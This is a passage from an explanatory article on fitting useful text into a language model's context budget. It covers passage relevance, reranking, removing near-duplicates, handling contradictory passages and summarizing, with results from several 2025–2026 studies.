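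Liu and colleagues attribute these results to the lower relevance of lower-ranked passages. On ASQA, 47% of the top five passages contained a correct answer, but only 21% of those ranked 11th to 30th did. This drop can explain why performance levels off as passages are added but not, by itself, why it fell on ASQA. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models may benefit from more passages.

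### Getting more useful text into the same budget

Even recent models can answer much better when irrelevant text is removed from the prompt. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) tested two of them on 180 multiple-choice questions about which reply would best suit a user, given a chat history of about 39,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-terra scored 43.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.4%. Both scored 15.6 points higher when given only the relevant evidence, but that gain assumes the evidence is selected perfectly. With a practical relevance filter that kept 5% of the text, they only matched their full-history scores, though the smaller prompt saved money.

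Reranking is usually the first improvement to try. Most rerankers are cross-encoders, which read the question and a passage together. This is slower but more accurate than comparing embeddings. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) found a cross-encoder consistently better than embeddings on a collection of fewer than 100 chunks, small enough to score every chunk for every question. Larger systems rerank only the first few dozen or few hundred results. Reranking can reach the same recall with fewer tokens, but the irrelevant passages it leaves near the top tend to be the most misleading.

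Removing near-duplicates frees space in the prompt, especially when neighbouring chunks overlap. A common method scores each candidate by its similarity to the question, minus a penalty for its similarity to passages already chosen. *AdaGReS* (2025) adjusts the penalty to the token budget, since duplicates waste a larger share of a small prompt.

The measured gains from redundancy penalties are small. With 160 tokens of context, Bala measured an F1 score of 0.410 with a standard penalty (maximal marginal relevance, or MMR) and 0.400 without it. A method that also rewarded covering the question's terms and drawing on different documents reached 0.451. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, MMR raised portfolio recall only from 0.237 to 0.239. Merging overlapping chunks is still worthwhile because it shortens the prompt without losing information.

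Contradictory passages are a more serious problem, best fixed before retrieval by removing outdated versions of a document from the index or attaching a date to every chunk. Restoring the passages to document order takes almost no computation, and in the DOS RAG experiments it improved answers from the same chunks.

Summaries save the most space but can lose details. *ContextBudget* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents that had only 8K tokens of context and had to answer several questions in one session. The score was the sum of F1 over all the questions. For Qwen3-30B, summarizing earlier steps made almost no difference with two questions (0.92 with summaries, 0.94 without), but raised the score from 0.21 to 2.85 with 32 questions. Summarizing therefore matters most when the material would otherwise overflow the window.

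The effect of summarizing also depends on the type of text. *Aggron* (2026) found that summaries preserved accuracy on research tasks full of wordy web results but lowered it by up to 6 points on coding tasks, where exact wording probably matters more. Belcak and colleagues found that selective notes worked better than ordinary summaries, which try to represent everything fairly. The best notes repeated the task almost word for word, recorded the current plan and kept whatever the remaining work needed. They also included pointers to the sources, which let the model go back for a figure or qualification the notes left out.
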